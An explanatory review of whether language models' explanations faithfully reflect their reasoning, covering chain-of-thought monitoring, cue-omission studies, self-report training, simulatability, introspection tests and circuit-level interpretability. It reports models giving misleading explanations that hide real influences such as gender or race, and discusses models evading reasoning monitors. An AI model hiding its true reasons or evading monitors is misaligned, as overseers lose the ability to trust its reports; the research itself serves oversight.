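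A monitor, meaning a person or program that reads a model's reasoning to catch an agent planning a theft, for example, only needs the plan to appear there, even if the reasoning omits other influences on the agent's decisions. If a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out the steps, the steps have to appear in the text, unless the model writes them in a form that the monitor can't read. Emmons and others (2025) make this claim in the title of their paper, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. Lanham and colleagues' results are consistent with it, since their model depended most on its reasoning in algebra, where it performed worst without any reasoning.

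The hint experiments are a poor guide to tasks that require written steps, because following a hint takes no reasoning. A model can copy the professor's answer in one step and write about something else. The omission rates are therefore a reason to doubt that chains of thought reveal simple influences, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a model could hide a long plan. And a model that needs written steps to do algebra may still not mention that an applicant's gender affected its answer.

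The omission rates also come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and may differ for newer ones. Reasoning models write a long "thinking" text and then a shorter answer for the user. They may mention a cue in one but not the other, so the omission rate can depend on which text researchers check. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this divergence in models whose developers publish the weights.

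### Training models to mention causes

If ordinary training doesn't reward accurate self-report, developers could reward it directly. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) did this with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. Their cues were either opinions, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", or random words. The model explained its answer after giving it, and received a reward if the explanation mentioned a cue that had changed the answer or left out one that hadn't.

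For random words, Phi-CCT rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. For opinions, the paper reports 0.66 and 0.61. It gives the same two figures for a different task, in which the models only had to predict whether a cue would change their answer, so one pair may be a mistake. The gains held on datasets the models hadn't seen in training.

They carried over much less well to a different kind of cue. After training on random words, Llama scored 0.18 when the cue was someone's opinion. Qwen showed no similar transfer, and training on opinions didn't help either model with random words.

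Cheah and colleagues balanced their data so that half of the cues changed the answer, which makes Phi-CCT higher than it would be in ordinary use. Suppose that Llama's 0.54 came from mentioning 77% of the influential cues and 23% of the others. If only a tenth of the cues were influential, the same behaviour would give a score of about 0.36. The researchers also recorded, before training began, which cues changed the answer. Since training can change the answers too, they warn that part of the gain may come from the models' decisions coming to match those earlier records more closely.

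Separate training on the prediction task produced a useful contrast. It greatly improved the models' predictions of whether a cue would change their own answer. But when asked for an explanation, these models still often wrote that the word had not affected their decision. A model can evidently learn to predict an influence without learning to disclose it. (It may have learned which words usually change answers, which would require no knowledge of its own computation.)

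Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained models to name the word that most affected their answer. They identified this word by replacing each word of a text with a neutral marker and finding the replacement that most reduced the probability of the model's answer. They then tested whether removing the word the model named changed its answer. On a set of short messages classified by sentiment, the share of cases in which it did rose from 12% to 30% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 14% to 26% for a 13-billion-parameter model.

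Even perfect explanations could not have scored much higher than this. The words that the researchers had selected for training changed the answer in only 34% and 30% of a sample of cases, since many sentiments don't depend on any one word. Training did not always help, and the smaller model's score on news articles fell from 25% to 20%. Training on single words also helped when the models could name several. Doi and colleagues report that the improvement carried over between forms of explanation, for example from naming the important word to rewriting the sentence so that the answer changes.

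Admoni and colleagues trained models to prefer explanations that drew on the same question words as the answer. The improvement carried over to new sets of questions, but not from one attribution method to another. For example, a model trained on LIME scores did not improve when measured with Integrated Gradients. This suggests that the training taught the models to do well on a particular measure more than to report their reasons in general.

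The same doubt applies to training on planted cues. An auditor of a hiring model wants to learn about influences that nobody thought to plant, so it matters more that the training transfers to new kinds of cue than to new questions. Siegel and colleagues also warn that if developers reward faithfulness together with human approval, a model could learn to explain itself faithfully except where people would disapprove of the real reason.

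## Whether a model's own explanation predicts its behaviour

The mention test covers only the cues that an experimenter thought to plant. A reader can also check an explanation by using it to predict the model's answers to related inputs. If a model says it diagnosed heart disease mainly because of the patient's age, the reader can expect a different answer for a much younger patient with the same symptoms, and can test this by asking the model about such a patient. An explanation is simulatable to the degree that it helps the reader make these predictions correctly.

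### Simulatability gain

An observer can often predict a model's answer without any explanation. If the model says that a 60-year-old man has heart disease, it will probably say the same about a 61-year-old with the same test results. The observer therefore has to predict twice, once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement in accuracy by the largest improvement possible:

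$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If an explanation raises an observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the normalised gain is 0.09/0.30, or 0.30, which means the explanation removed 30% of the observer's errors. The gain is negative if the explanation made the predictions worse. If the observer had started at 0.90, the same increase of 0.09 would give a gain of 0.90, so small differences in accuracy look large when the model's answers are easy to predict.

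The two inputs also have to be similar. In an example from earlier work, a model's explanation for why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea is that the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. To predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer would need to know what weight the model assigns to the bill, which was irrelevant to the first comparison.

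### Eighteen models

Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models answered two-choice questions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has diabetes, whether an employee will soon leave, or which group of people a self-driving car should hit. The researchers used 1,000 pairs of related cases from each dataset. Outside the moral dilemmas, each pair was two existing records that differed in at most two features. Using existing records avoids impossible cases, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40.

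Five language models acted as observers. Each saw the first case, the model's answer to it and the second case, and predicted the second answer with and without the explanation. Results for six of the 18 models were:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All five observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
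| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Gains ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the largest gain, and size made no clear difference among the proprietary models. For the Qwen models, the explanation written for the user helped observers more than the chain of thought, which was about five times as long.

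The gains depend partly on the observer. The two strongest observers, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, improved by about 5 points, while the other three improved by 11 or 12. Without an explanation, all five predicted a change too often. When a model gave the same answer to both cases, they wrongly predicted a different answer 17% to 39% of the time, compared with 12% to 20% when they had the explanation. The explanation could have caused some of this drop just by making the first answer sound well supported, whether or not it gave the right reasons.

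Mayne, Kang and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it, and they put the rate at roughly 5% to 15%. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It continued straight and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. The stated principle predicts only the first choice, while a preference for sparing women would predict both. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

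Each model answered each case only once, so a single reversal could be due to chance. Repeated runs of two models suggest that random variation accounts for a minority of the errors. If observers had always predicted Qwen 3 32B's most common answer, the gain would have been 78% instead of 36%. Another weakness is that the misleading rate counts every case in which all five observers were wrong with the explanation, even if they would also have been wrong without it.

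The gain also varied widely between subjects. The mean was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the moral dilemmas, where the explanations of all four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models made predictions worse. In the income task, changes in race, sex or age were no more likely than other changes to go with highly misleading explanations. But an auditor can't rely on average results to rule out individual cases. In one income case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its prediction when a person's race and marital status changed, although its explanation had mentioned neither.

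### When another model writes the explanation

A self-explanation might help observers predict a model's behaviour only because it contains sensible medical or economic reasoning. To test this, Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. They used the top three models from each family. The models' own explanations gave average gains of 30% to 36%, compared with 28% to 33% for the replacements. The advantage of self-explanations ranged from 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5 and was statistically reliable in every family.

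An explanation by another model provided about nine tenths of the gain in observers' prediction accuracy. Since observers were right about 70% of the time without any explanation, the model's own explanation led to roughly one more correct prediction in every hundred than another model's did.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues nevertheless take this advantage as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates privileged access with hunger, which people can notice in themselves without observing their own behaviour. The corresponding claim about a language model is that its report depends on internal states an outside observer can't see, not only on inferences anyone could make.

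The comparison is too weak to establish this. The other models matched the one being explained on a single answer and were given none of its other answers. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised how recently the person had joined, while Claude mentioned low pay, a junior position, age and education. For a similar employee with longer service and more education, all five observers predicted the model's answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's. This could happen without a model examining how it reached its answer, if each model had learned different associations about who leaves a job and drew on them both to answer and to explain.

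A fairer test would compare a model's predictions of its own behaviour with those of a second model trained on many of the first model's answers. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so more accurately than the second model.

This is better evidence that a model has information about itself that its past answers don't supply. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that the model may simply simulate its own forward pass, working out how it would answer the hypothetical question and reporting the result. Other models have different weights, so they couldn't do this as well, but predicting an answer this way doesn't require knowing the reasons for it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in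 Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) draws a similar distinction between modelling oneself and introspecting. It also cites a test in which two decision rules fitted a situation equally well, and models were only slightly better than chance at predicting which one they would use.

Studies of models without this kind of fine-tuning have found little self-knowledge. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) accounted for how similar two models' internal predictions were, since a model can predict a similar model well without special access. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models' stated judgments about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, tracked their own probabilities no better than those of other models. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models about their sampling temperature, which controls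 how randomly they choose tokens. Their answers were no better than chance or another model's answers.

### Stating what would change the answer

A rejected loan applicant may ask the model what would have to be different for it to approve the loan. A specific answer, such as a higher income, is a self-generated counterfactual. The applicant can test it by resubmitting the application with that change in a new session.

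Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, on tasks with few enough possible inputs to try them all. In one task, a model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. The researchers collected the model's answer to all 1,920 combinations, so they knew exactly where its answers changed.

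When the researchers asked only for a change that would reverse the prediction, the suggested change did so 97% of the time on this task, averaged over the models. But the models often changed far more than they needed to. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest available values for floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors in 46% of cases. Those answers are correct, but they give readers almost no information about the point at which o3's prediction changes.

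When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would reverse the model's answer, the share of proposed changes that did reverse it fell from 97% to 36% on the income task. Across all three tasks, models found the smallest effective change only 15% of the time.

The reasoning models picked the closest of four alternatives 98% to 100% of the time, so difficulty in comparing sizes of change doesn't explain their failures. The answers were also stable enough to predict. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways, 91% of the changes that had failed for Llama 3.3 70B failed under every wording. In the 30 chains of thought they read from a DeepSeek-R1 model, it never explicitly tried to predict its own answer and often wrote as if some other system made the decision. Telling it to consider its own likely answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

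*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models could reverse their own classifications of film reviews and sentence pairs by making small edits to the text. The share of edits that succeeded rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues had found no clear relationship between success at this task and general ability.

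The difference may come from the tasks. A model that understands English can reverse most of its own verdicts on film reviews by replacing "terrible" with "wonderful", and would probably succeed with another model's verdicts too. General knowledge helps much less in finding the exact age at which a particular model starts to predict a high income. Since Kalyvas and colleagues did not compare each model's edits with edits by other models, the models' success rates may reflect skill at the task more than self-knowledge.

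They also found that a more convincing explanation can be less accurate about the model's behaviour. When they had models identify the key evidence before editing, the edits overlapped more with passages that human annotators had marked as important, but reversed the classification less often.

### Training models to report their internals

Researchers can also compare a model's reports with measurements taken inside it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, made a fixed target model the subject of the explanations and trained an explainer, often a copy of the target, to answer three kinds of question about it:

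- What kind of text activates a given sparse autoencoder feature?
- If an activation is replaced with its value from another prompt (activation patching), does the output change, and to what?
- If a hint such as "Hint: A" is removed from a multiple-choice question, does the answer change, and to what?

For the last two, the researchers ran the intervention on the target and used the result as the correct answer. With Qwen3-8B as the target, the explainers got the whole answer right this often:

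| Explainer | Replacing an activation | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Before training, Qwen's explanations described a hint as affecting its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen questions so that about half the answers changed. Training corrected most of this underreporting. Qwen's advantage over Llama on hints may come partly from simulation, since a copy of Qwen can compute what Qwen would answer without the hint.

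The results for features suggest a different source of privileged access, the similarity between the explainer's activations and the target model's. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 for descriptions of its own features, compared with 70 for Qwen3-8B and at most 74 for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the target, scored 77. The explainers received each feature as a vector inserted into their input, so a model with similar activations could interpret it about as well as the target could. Li and colleagues found that this similarity predicted how well an explainer did. An auditor might therefore be able to use a closely related model's explanations instead of relying on the target's own.

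These explainers are at most as reliable as the measurements they were trained on. The feature descriptions came from an automated procedure that looks for text on which a feature is active, so an accurate description doesn't show how the feature affects the output. The patching answers do concern effects, but the best explainer got more than a third of them wrong. Li and colleagues recommend checking such reports against direct experiments when the stakes are high.

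### Detecting an injected concept

Lindsey's main experiment tested whether models can notice a change to their activations without being trained to do so. As Singh and colleagues describe it, Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into them, added a vector for a concept to their activations in some trials, and asked what they detected. The models often missed the injections but rarely reported one that hadn't happened. Nothing in the prompt indicated which trials had an injection, so the reports must have depended on the model's internal state.

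Singh and colleagues doubt that the models in Lindsey's experiment were detecting interventions on their activations, because a model that noticed only that something was unusual would give the same answers. They couldn't test the same Claude model, so they repeated the experiment with open models. They also added trials that manipulated only the prompt, with sentences such as "You are obsessed with X". Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they also reported injections in the prompt-only trials. When the researchers added "manipulated prompt" as a possible answer, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

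Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a model could monitor its own states and still be unable to tell where a disturbance came from. Their result means the experiment no longer supports a strong claim of introspection, but it doesn't prove that models can't introspect. The experiment also tests something very different from what a user asks, because a model that can report that something is unusual may still be unable to say why it rejected an applicant.

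In an experiment that Singh and colleagues also describe, Plunkett and others (2025) trained models to make decisions using random weights for different features. The models could then report those weights accurately. They may have recalled stored facts about themselves instead of observing the decision as they made it, but the reports would still be useful to a user who wants to know which features matter.

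A model can report its internal states accurately without having access to them. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, models saw sentences with labels derived from their own activations and learned to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did as well using only the tokens' initial embeddings, before any layer had processed them. When they derived the labels from an activation direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the most common label.

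### Prediction without the right process

The main objection to using simulatability as a test of faithfulness is that an explanation can predict a model's answers without describing how the model produced them. Of the two earlier programs that score the text "not bad", one looks up the whole text and the other adds numbers for the words and their combination. The explanation "I count both words as negative but add a bonus when 'not' comes directly before 'bad'" predicts every score in the table for either program. Its normalised gain would be 1 for both, even though it wrongly describes the program that looks up the text.

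An explanation can also be faithful without helping to predict behaviour. In another moral dilemma with equal numbers of deaths, GPT-5.2's explanation was that it had picked an option arbitrarily because it had to choose. If that was true, the explanation was faithful, but it would not help an observer predict the next choice. Mayne, Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure gives no credit for such explanations, even when they are faithful.

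Whether the objection matters depends on how the reader will use the explanation. A loan applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would change the decision needs a correct prediction, and she has little need to know how the model reaches its answer. The same is true of a doctor who wants to know which similar patients a model would diagnose the same way. For these uses, simulatability is the right test, and it is stricter than asking whether the explanation sounds reasonable.

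A developer repairing a fault has to know which computation to change, and an explanation that only predicts the outputs doesn't identify it. Knowing the computation also matters when people will rely on the model in situations unlike the test. If a model's refusals depend on the mention of a demographic group, an explanation that attributes them to toxicity may predict its answers on one set of prompts and fail on another. For Qwen 3 32B, the explanations' normalised gain fell as the researchers let the second case differ in up to three features, and then up to five.

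## How interventions inside the model test a mechanism

A developer who wants to know which computation to repair can change one and see how the output changes. The two programs for scoring "not bad" gave the same outputs on every text, and only setting the stored value for "bad" to zero distinguished them. The stored values in a language model are unlabelled, so researchers first have to find which activations matter to an answer. They most often use activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another.

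### Activation patching

*PatchLens* (2026) explains the method with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model continues with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it continues with "Rome". Researchers call the prompt with the behaviour they want to explain the clean prompt. They call the other one corrupted, although there is nothing wrong with it. The experiment takes three forward passes:

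1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. Let the later layers compute as usual.

Suppose the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 3.0 for the clean prompt, −1.0 for the corrupted prompt and 2.0 after patching. The recovery is the share of the gap that the patch closed:

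$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2.0-(-1.0)}{3.0-(-1.0)} = 0.75$$

A recovery of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the clean logit difference. Researchers usually repeat the third pass for every layer and position. The recoveries don't have to add up to 1, because later activations contain information that earlier ones passed on. If we patch the residual stream at the last position after the final layer, the recovery is 1 in any transformer, since the logits depend on nothing else. A high recovery late in the network may therefore reveal very little about the mechanism.

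Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can find. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds the activations related to the landmark, while patching between an English prompt and its Italian translation finds those related to the language. A component that does the same work for both prompts won't show up, even if the model could not answer without it.

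Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than other measures, but because the corrupted run favours "Rome", a patch that only damages the model can look like a partial success. In the example above, a patch that wiped out both preferences would bring the logit difference to 0 and the recovery to 0.25. The researcher can detect this by looking at the two logits separately. Probabilities distort the size of an effect here, as they do in Shapley values.

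### Necessity and sufficiency

Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising does the reverse, copying corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether the clean ones were necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results for the same component.

Suppose component C produces the answer only if both A and B supply the right signal. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone doesn't restore it, because B still has its corrupted value. If C needs only one of the two signals, denoising either A or B restores the answer, but noising only one has no effect because the other still works. Leave-one-out scores fail in the same way as noising when either a rash or a fever is enough for a diagnosis.

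A denoising test can also succeed when the patched component is only part of the mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its saved value from the clean run already includes the head's effect. Noising shows that the head is also necessary.

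Researchers use several other interventions, which answer somewhat different questions:

| Intervention | What the researcher changes | What an effect on the output shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Replaces an activation with zero or its average | The model needed something in that activation |
| Noising | Puts a corrupted activation into the clean run | The clean activation was necessary on this prompt |
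| Denoising | Puts a clean activation into the corrupted run | The clean activation was sufficient on this prompt |
| Path patching | Changes only what one component passes to another | That connection carries relevant information |
| Steering | Adds a direction to an activation, or makes a feature stronger or weaker | The output responds to that direction |

Setting an activation to zero can cause damage unrelated to the task, because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the activation's usual value. Replacing the activation with its average across the prompts keeps what is constant, such as the fact that a head is writing some name, and removes what varies, such as which name.

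Steering can test whether adding a direction to the activations is sufficient to produce a behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model ordinarily uses that direction to produce it. Conversely, Joshi and colleagues cite work in which a probe accurately predicted a behaviour from a direction in the activations, but steering along that direction did not reliably change the behaviour.

### How GPT-2 picks the right name

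The best-known complete example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small continues prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the indirect object's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the subject's, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model and task, perhaps because it counts any wrong next token as a failure, not only the other name.

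A simple method for solving the task is to find all the names so far, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads carry out roughly this method. They call this set of heads a circuit.

They found the heads by working backwards from the logits with path patching. For each sentence, they made a corrupted version with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, they replaced its activation with the one from the corrupted version and kept every other head at its original value. They then looked for heads that affected the ones they had already found, and repeated this step towards the input.

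| Group | Heads | Proposed job | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | Copy the name they attend to into the output | Their output matrices copy names over 95% of the time, against under 20% for an average head |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to | The same test with the sign reversed gives 98%, against 12% for an average head |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from the subject, "John" | Patching their path to the name movers moves attention back to the first "John" |
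| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Signal at the second "John" that the name is a repeat, and where it stood before | Two of them also attend to earlier copies of a token in random sequences |
| Induction heads | 4 | Provide the same signal by another route | Two of them pass the usual test for induction heads on random sequences |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record which token came before, for the induction heads to match | Patching them into the induction heads' keys lowers the logit difference |
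| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over if the name movers fail | They became important after the researchers removed the name movers |

Attention weights suggested several of these roles. For instance, the name movers gave the indirect object an average weight of 0.59. But the weight alone didn't show whether the heads promoted that name or suppressed it, since the negative name movers have much the same attention pattern as the name movers.

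Wang and colleagues' most informative experiment was on the S-inhibition heads. These heads could direct the name movers away from the name "John" or from the position where it first appeared. To separate these signals, the researchers patched in the heads' outputs from sentences with different names or a different name order. The table gives the resulting logit difference, which was 3.55 without patching.

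| Signal about the name | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal made the model prefer "John" regardless of the name signal. When both signals were reversed, the model preferred the wrong name almost as strongly as it had preferred the right one. Wang and colleagues approximate all six results as the sum of a contribution of 2.31 from position and 0.99 from the name, each positive or negative according to the signal, with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference. Damage to the heads would be unlikely to produce this pattern, although it could have lowered the logit difference.

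The evidence for the earlier steps is less complete. Patching a reversed position signal into the duplicate token and induction heads had at least 88% of the effect of patching it into the S-inhibition heads, so the signal probably comes from those earlier heads. But Wang and colleagues say they omitted some checks for lack of time, and they did not work out how the induction heads produce a position signal.

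### Backup heads

To see whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated the three they had found, all at once. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated, including some that previously had only a small effect. The negative name movers also reduced the logit difference less, and one of them began to increase it.

The name movers were doing most of the copying, but other heads compensated after the ablation. Someone who had only run this ablation might have concluded that the name movers were idle. An ablation with no effect shows that a component wasn't necessary on those prompts, but the component may still have been the main cause of the answer. Path patching had revealed the name movers' importance because it kept the other heads at their original values, which prevented those heads from compensating.

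Backup components usually replace only part of an ablated component's effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components restored about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, ablating a head that normally adds 1.0 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.3. Ranking heads by ablation effect would place this head below one that adds 0.5 and has no backup.

Wang and colleagues guess that the backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but they did not test this. They know less about these heads than about the others. They included the eight whose effect after the ablation exceeded an arbitrary 2% threshold, and only four of these closely resemble name movers.

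### Testing the whole circuit

Researchers can test a proposed circuit as a whole. Let $F(M)$ be the full model's average logit difference and $F(C)$ the average when only the heads in the circuit $C$ work normally. Wang and colleagues replaced the other heads' activations with averages over sentences containing three unrelated names, then applied three criteria.

Faithfulness here means that the circuit performs the task about as well as the full model, not that an explanation is accurate. The model's score, $F(M)$, was 3.56. The circuit's score, $F(C)$, was 0.46 lower, which is 87% of the model's score.

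A circuit can pass this test even if it leaves out heads that the model uses. If a model has two copies of a mechanism and either is enough, a circuit with one copy will look perfect. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to remain similar when the same set of heads $K$ is removed from both:

$$\text{incompleteness}(K) = |F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|$$

Removing one of the two copies leaves that circuit with neither, while the full model still has the other, so the score is high. For GPT-2, the score was low when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or an entire group. When they searched for the sets that raised the score most, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. The circuit clearly fails this stricter test, and the sets it failed on had no obvious interpretation.

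Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make its contribution visible. With that set removed, every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its normal value, or about 0.04. This threshold is low, so some of the 26 heads contribute very little.

A comparison with a smaller circuit shows why faithfulness isn't enough. The smaller circuit had 13 heads and left out all the backup and negative name movers, yet its gap from the model was only 0.1, so it would be the better explanation if faithfulness were the only test. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads showed that it was less complete, although the search for the most damaging sets gave equally bad results for both circuits.

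The researchers also left the feed-forward blocks intact for all these measurements. GPT-2 small can still do the task if they remove any single block except the first, but it fails if they remove all the later ones together. The 87% therefore measures how well 26 heads can replace all 144 while the rest of the network stays intact.

### Features and replacement models

An attention head or feed-forward block is a coarse unit because it does different things in different texts. Single neurons are no better, since many respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons.

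Sparse autoencoders try to recover the separate concepts. An encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $a$, most of which are zero, and a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from the list:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets low values to zero. Training the autoencoder keeps the difference between $\hat{x}$ and $x$ small and the number of nonzero entries low. Each entry is called a feature, and its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the activation. Researchers label a feature by reading texts in which it is active, so they still have to intervene to learn what it does.

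*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes sparse autoencoders from transcoders, which are trained to reproduce a feed-forward block's output from its input. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a type of transcoder whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of every feed-forward block from that layer on. They used it to build a replacement model, a copy of the language model with these features in place of its feed-forward blocks.

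The largest copy of an 18-layer model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of prompts in a test that left out easy ones. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add a correction at each step for what the features failed to reproduce, and keep the attention weights at the original model's values. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but the corrections guarantee this, so the match is no evidence that the two use the same mechanism.

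With the attention weights and normalisation fixed, the effect of one feature on the input to another is linear. The researchers can then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens, the active features, the corrections and the possible outputs, and the connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up the linear routes between them. The input to a feature is the sum of its incoming connections. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so software removes the weak ones, and the researchers group similar features by hand.

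These graphs show what information attention moved between positions but not why the model attended to those positions. A later article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for this research, adds the computation that determines where the model attends and reports confirming some earlier hypotheses.

An attribution graph describes the copy, so it is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. In one test of many feature pairs, the graphs' predicted influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature. When the researchers made the same change in the copy and the original, the results were similar one layer later. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so the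 graph is more reliable for a single step than for a long chain of steps.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. In one case, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a group of features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". When the researchers suppressed these features and activated ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This swap is better evidence than suppression alone, because many kinds of damage could remove "Austin" but few would produce the capital of California.

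### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also compared a graph with the model's own explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95. When asked how, it described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

The graph shows two parallel paths. One works with approximate sizes, through features that respond to adding a number near 36 to one near 60 and lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other works with the last digit, through features that respond to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 and lead to features for sums ending in 5. Together the two paths produce the answer, 95. The researchers found the same kinds of feature when they traced the answer in the conversation where the model had described carrying.

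Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths on the prompt "calc: 36+59=". When they suppressed the features for either number's last digit, the rest of the last-digit path weakened and the approximate path stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the approximate features did the reverse. These results support the claim that the two paths are separate.

The effects on the answer are harder to interpret. When the features for the final 6 were suppressed, the model answered 98 with high confidence, which would be the sum if both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the first result.

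Lindsey and colleagues got a clearer result with a citation in which the model had to predict a journal's year of publication. They replaced the features for adding 6 and 9 with features for adding 9 and 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The last-digit features therefore affect the answer predictably, and the model uses them outside explicit sums.

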